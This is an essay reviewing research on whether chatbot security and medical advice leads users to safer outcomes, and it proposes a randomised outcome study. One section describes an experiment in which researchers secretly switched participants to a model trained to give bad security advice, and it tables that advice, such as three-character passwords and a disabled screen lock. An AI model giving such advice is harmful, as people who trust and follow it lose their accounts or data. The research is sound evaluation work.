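An answer protects users only if they understand it, act on it and the action works. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells someone with a hijacked email account to delete an unfamiliar forwarding rule. The user might mistake the rule for a spam filter and leave it alone, or understand the advice but put it off. They might also delete the rule at once and still lose the account because the intruder has their phone too. The answer gets the same rubric score in each case, which is why the research group at NYU wants evaluators to move from "answer quality" to "outcome quality".

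### What survivors thought of the advice

In their study of technology-facilitated abuse, Prakash and colleagues asked survivors to rate actionability because they thought experts couldn't judge it. They screened 1,133 people on Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants, using questions that didn't mention partner abuse. This identified 141 survivors, and 114 of them completed the main survey. Each survivor read five questions with a chatbot's answer to each, and rated how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow. This gave 570 sets of ratings for 180 answers.

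Survivors were at least "somewhat confident" about more than 87% of the answers from Aimee and Claude, and 72% of those from Ruth. But they often disagreed about the same answer, with an intraclass correlation below 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. This may reflect their different circumstances rather than carelessness. Getting a separate phone plan is easy for someone with their own income and hard for someone whose spouse pays the bills, so an average rating can hide the fact that some people can't use the advice.

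Confidence was also a poor indicator of safety. Aimee's answers got the highest average confidence rating (2.35 out of 3) and the lowest difficulty rating, yet experts had rated its answers unsafe more often than any other chatbot's. One possible reason is that advice is easier to follow when it leaves out warnings and awkward steps.

Survivors didn't rate the answers that experts had rated perfect significantly higher than other answers. This is weak evidence that quality as judged by experts makes no difference to users, because there were only 22 perfect answers and the researchers split the answers by chatbot before comparing them. One chatbot, Aimee, had just two perfect answers, each rated by three or four people.

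The survivors' comments are more informative than their ratings. They mentioned technical challenges 92 times, fear of escalation 72 times, overwhelming answers 71 times and money 43 times. Ruth, which opens every reply with a standard preamble, accounted for 41 of the complaints about overwhelming answers. One of its replies was 692 words long.

One participant feared that getting a separate phone plan could start an argument with their spouse about why they wanted it. Someone in that position may be right to ignore the advice, so an evaluator shouldn't count every ignored recommendation as a failure.

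The survivors rated answers to other people's questions, and none of them had to carry out the advice. Prakash and colleagues didn't test chatbots on live cases of abuse because they worried about retraumatising survivors.

### Does it help to motivate people?

People often ignore security advice they could easily follow, because they are busy with something else. A research group at Carnegie Mellon tried to change this by adding a few sentences to the user's question. In these sentences, the group told the chatbot that the user was not a technical expert and asked it to explain the risks of ignoring its advice and how critical those risks were.

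In *Generating Effective Answers to People's Everyday Cybersecurity Questions*, Balaji, Duesterwald and colleagues first tried this on seven questions they had written, and members of the team graded the answers. With the added sentences, GPT-4's score for motivation rose by 52%, from 0.60 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy didn't change significantly (0.98 before and 1.00 after).

The motivation scores improved partly because the prompt asked for answers that highlighted risks, and graders gave those answers the highest marks. The graders judged whether people could understand and use the advice by imagining three users, including a 70-year-old who struggles with his smartphone. All the graders had technical backgrounds, so they may have misjudged what he would find difficult.

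Accuracy did fall in one case, from 0.94 to 0.80, when a different prompt asked Llama 2 for enough detail to act on. Extra steps give a model more chances to make mistakes, so evaluators should check accuracy again after any change meant to make advice more practical.

In *Can a Cybersecurity Question Answering Assistant Help Change User Behavior?*, Duesterwald, Yang and Sadeh (2025) then tested the motivating prompt with people who asked their own questions. They built a browser extension that sent questions to GPT-4, and randomly assigned participants to get answers with or without the prompt. Participants asked at least two security questions a day on ten days within two weeks, and reported each evening whether they had followed the advice. The 51 people who finished evaluated 1,045 answers.

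| Measure | With the prompt | Without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers whose advice the user had followed | 51% | 40% |
| Answers whose advice the user had followed, or probably or definitely would | 81% | 67% |
| Answers rated "very helpful" | 72% | 65% |
| Average understanding, out of 5 | 4.71 | 4.63 |
| Average ease of following the advice, out of 5 | 4.66 | 4.56 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last two were not. So the prompt seems to have made people more willing to act, without making the advice much easier to understand or follow. But users rated their own understanding, and someone who has misunderstood an answer can still feel sure they understood it.

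The 11-point rise in advice followed is encouraging but uncertain. Participants reported their own behaviour, and nobody checked their settings. Although the researchers split people evenly between two groups, only 19 finished in the group with the prompt, compared with 32 in the other. If the longer answers drove away people who were less interested in security, those who remained would have followed more advice anyway.

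The researchers also analysed the 1,045 answers as if each were independent, although many came from the same person. If lasting differences between people explained a fifth of the variation in whether they followed advice, the margin of error on the 11-point difference would be about 14 points instead of 6.

Six of the ten people interviewed afterwards said they had mixed genuine questions with more general or made-up ones to meet the daily quota.

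The research team reviewed the answers and found them accurate in both groups, but didn't publish accuracy scores. One of their examples suggests that the prompt can lead to exaggeration. When a user asked about clearing an iPhone's cache, the prompted answer included a warning that not clearing it could expose sensitive data and make apps malfunction. A HelpBench grader might well penalise this as alarming or excessive.

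Persuasive answers can also lead people to do things they don't need to do, so following more advice doesn't necessarily make them safer. One participant, who hadn't known that antivirus apps existed for Android phones, said the chatbot's answer led them to get one. Duesterwald and colleagues present this as a success, but the study of 900 end-user questions faulted chatbots for recommending antivirus software without qualification.

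### When people follow bad advice

*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would notice deliberately bad advice. The researchers told 15 people, none of them security professionals, that they were trying out a new chatbot for setting up a work laptop. Each person completed five tasks on a Windows virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers could monitor. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice.

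| Task | Bad advice |
|---|---|
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name |
| Firewall | Open two ports (20 and 21) that should stay closed |
| Antivirus | Run several antivirus programs at once |
| Encryption | Leave the laptop unencrypted |
| Screen lock | Turn it off, or set the longest possible delay |

The researchers report that participants used the bad advice in 16 of the 30 tasks where they received it (53%). But in their introduction, they report that eight people followed all of it and four followed some, which would make 20 tasks. Either way, with so few participants, the true rate could easily be 15 or 20 percentage points higher or lower.

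People were better at spotting bad advice when they could see why it was dangerous. Most distrusted the advice to turn off the screen lock. Fewer objected to running several antivirus programs, because extra layers of protection sound sensible. Some people followed advice they didn't trust. One set up the firewall as instructed despite having "little confidence" in the instructions, because they had no experience to rely on.

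After the chatbot told one participant to disable the screen lock, their trust rating rose from two to three out of five, apparently because it had correctly described where to find the setting. The participant left the lock on, but the example shows a problem with scoring steps and facts separately, because an answer can earn points for accurate directions that make its bad recommendation more persuasive.

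The experiment probably overstates how often people would follow such advice at home, because participants had no internet access and were told to base their decisions on the chatbot's advice. But real errors are often less obvious than a three-character password and may be harder to catch. The chatbot meant to give sound advice also made some unplanned mistakes, such as suggesting a 30-minute delay before the screen locks, and some participants accepted them.

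Expertise doesn't fully protect people from relying on wrong answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a test with 46 physicians who didn't know that some of the AI's answers were wrong. The answers made the physicians more accurate overall, but the physicians also relied on some of the wrong ones.

A chatbot's help also doesn't always improve on the user's own judgement. In *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection*, Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues (2025) asked 295 people to judge two legitimate emails and two unwanted or deceptive ones. About half had help from a chatbot running GPT-3.5. The researchers concluded that the chatbot may not help knowledgeable, confident users, and that some people relied on it instead of thinking for themselves. But they had chosen emails that GPT-3.5 classified correctly only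 half the time, so a more accurate chatbot might have helped.

A chatbot's help may not make people better at protecting themselves later. In a study of fake news, people discussed news items with a chatbot and then judged new items alone. MIT Media Lab reports that the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. But according to MIT News, roughly a quarter of participants thought they were getting better at detection while their performance declined. A scam checker could have the same effect, which would matter when a fraudster is on the phone and there is no time to ask a chatbot.

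### What happened when patients used good models

The best evidence that a good model doesn't guarantee a good result comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

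Participants read one or two descriptions of a medical problem and imagined it was happening to them. They chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers compared these choices with doctors' answers, and also gave the same descriptions directly to the models.

| How often someone or something named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
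|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, during a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, after the conversation | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first drop in the table happened partly because people left out information the model needed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The second drop happened because people often failed to pick the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of them were relevant.

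People with a chatbot chose the right level of medical care no more often than people without one. The group without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant medical condition.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Across scenarios, their scores at naming conditions showed no relationship to real people's scores, and their scores at choosing care showed only a weak one. This is a strong reason not to rely on simulated users to predict how real users will do, even though they cost little.

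The same two failures could easily occur in security. Someone with a hijacked account may not mention a forwarding rule because they have never looked for one. If a chatbot then lists six possible causes, the user has to work out which is most likely. A good adviser would ask questions first. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which doctors who had read a referral letter and questioned the patient reached the diagnosis that was eventually accepted in 66 of 80 cases. Single-message tests such as HelpBench can't measure how well chatbots question users.

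The drop would probably be a different size for security advice. The medical participants were imagining symptoms, whereas someone with a real account problem can check their settings, paste in a suspicious message and report that a step failed. They may also have no source as familiar and trusted as the National Health Service's website, which would make it easier for a chatbot to improve on what they would otherwise do. But a security problem can continue unnoticed after the user thinks they have fixed it, for example if an intruder still receives copies of their email.

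The medical trial ran from August to October 2024, and newer models may do better at asking questions and explaining their suggestions. It also measured people's decisions, not whether anyone's health improved. It is good evidence that chatbots need testing with people, but it can't show how much today's chatbots help with a hijacked account.

### How to test whether people end up safer

An outcome study needs a comparison group and must measure more than whether people followed the advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either their hobbies or a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem and 60% of those who had talked about hobbies said they had followed the chatbot's advice.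 But those who had discussed a problem had no lasting gain in well-being over the hobbies group.

To test this for security advice, researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot with a high rubric score, a chatbot with a low one, or their usual sources. Comparing the first two groups would show whether a higher score leads to better results, and comparing them with the third would show whether either chatbot is better than what people already do. Participants shouldn't know which chatbot they have.

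Each participant would get a test phone or laptop and a set of test accounts with a problem to solve. One person's email account might have an unfamiliar recovery address and a hidden forwarding rule. Another person might receive a fake bank message among several real ones. The instructions should describe only what a user would notice, such as friends receiving strange emails, and let participants word the question themselves. Wording the question was part of what patients in the medical trial found difficult, so the researchers should not do it for participants.

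The researchers would then record several results separately.

| Result | How to measure it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Ask the user what the intruder could still do | A user who copies the steps without knowing why |
| Action | Log the settings the user changes | Advice that people read but ignore |
| Safety | Try to get back in as the intruder | A problem that remains after the user has followed every step |
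| Harm | Count lockouts, lost files, destroyed evidence and passwords typed into fake pages | Advice that fixes one problem but causes another |
| False confidence | Ask whether the account is now safe, and compare the reply with the test | A user who stops looking too soon |
| Later skill | Give a new problem two weeks later, without a chatbot | Help that works only while the chatbot is available |

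A tester checking whether instructions work follows an answer exactly as written, but participants here can misunderstand the chatbot, ask it another question or give up, and all of those count towards the result. The analysis should include everyone assigned to a group, even if they dropped out, because a chatbot that makes people give up hasn't helped them.

Such a study would need about 390 people in each group, or 1,170 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 60% in the share of people who secure the account. Detecting a fall in serious harm from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 people per group. A study large enough to show that a chatbot helps people secure the account could therefore still miss a change in the rate of serious harm.

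### What researchers shouldn't test on people

Test accounts protect participants from losing their own money or data during the study, but participants can still follow bad advice after it ends. Lit and colleagues ended their experiment by revealing the deception and teaching everyone the correct advice. Researchers running a security trial should do the same, even if the bad advice was accidental, and should intervene if someone starts entering a real password.

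Filtering out harmful advice is another safeguard, but it also removes some of the harm the study is supposed to measure. Luettgau and colleagues partly solved this problem by recording what their filter blocked. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. A similar filter for security advice would probably catch dangerous instructions more reliably than missing warnings, which are harder for a model to detect.

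Test accounts can't reproduce a violent partner's reaction, and it would be unethical to test an unproven chatbot on survivors in danger without an adviser involved. A safer option is to have professional advisers use the chatbot and check its suggestions before passing them on. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a medical trial that offers a model for this. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI assistant, and analysed 9,347 patient visits.

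Clinics that help survivors with technology could divide their advisers in the same way and later ask survivors, through a safe channel, whether the monitoring had stopped and whether the abuse had worsened. But Prakash and colleagues knew of only three such clinics in the United States, so a trial might take years to recruit enough people. It would also measure how well advisers do with a chatbot's help, so its results might not apply to survivors who consult the same chatbot alone and have nobody to catch its mistakes.
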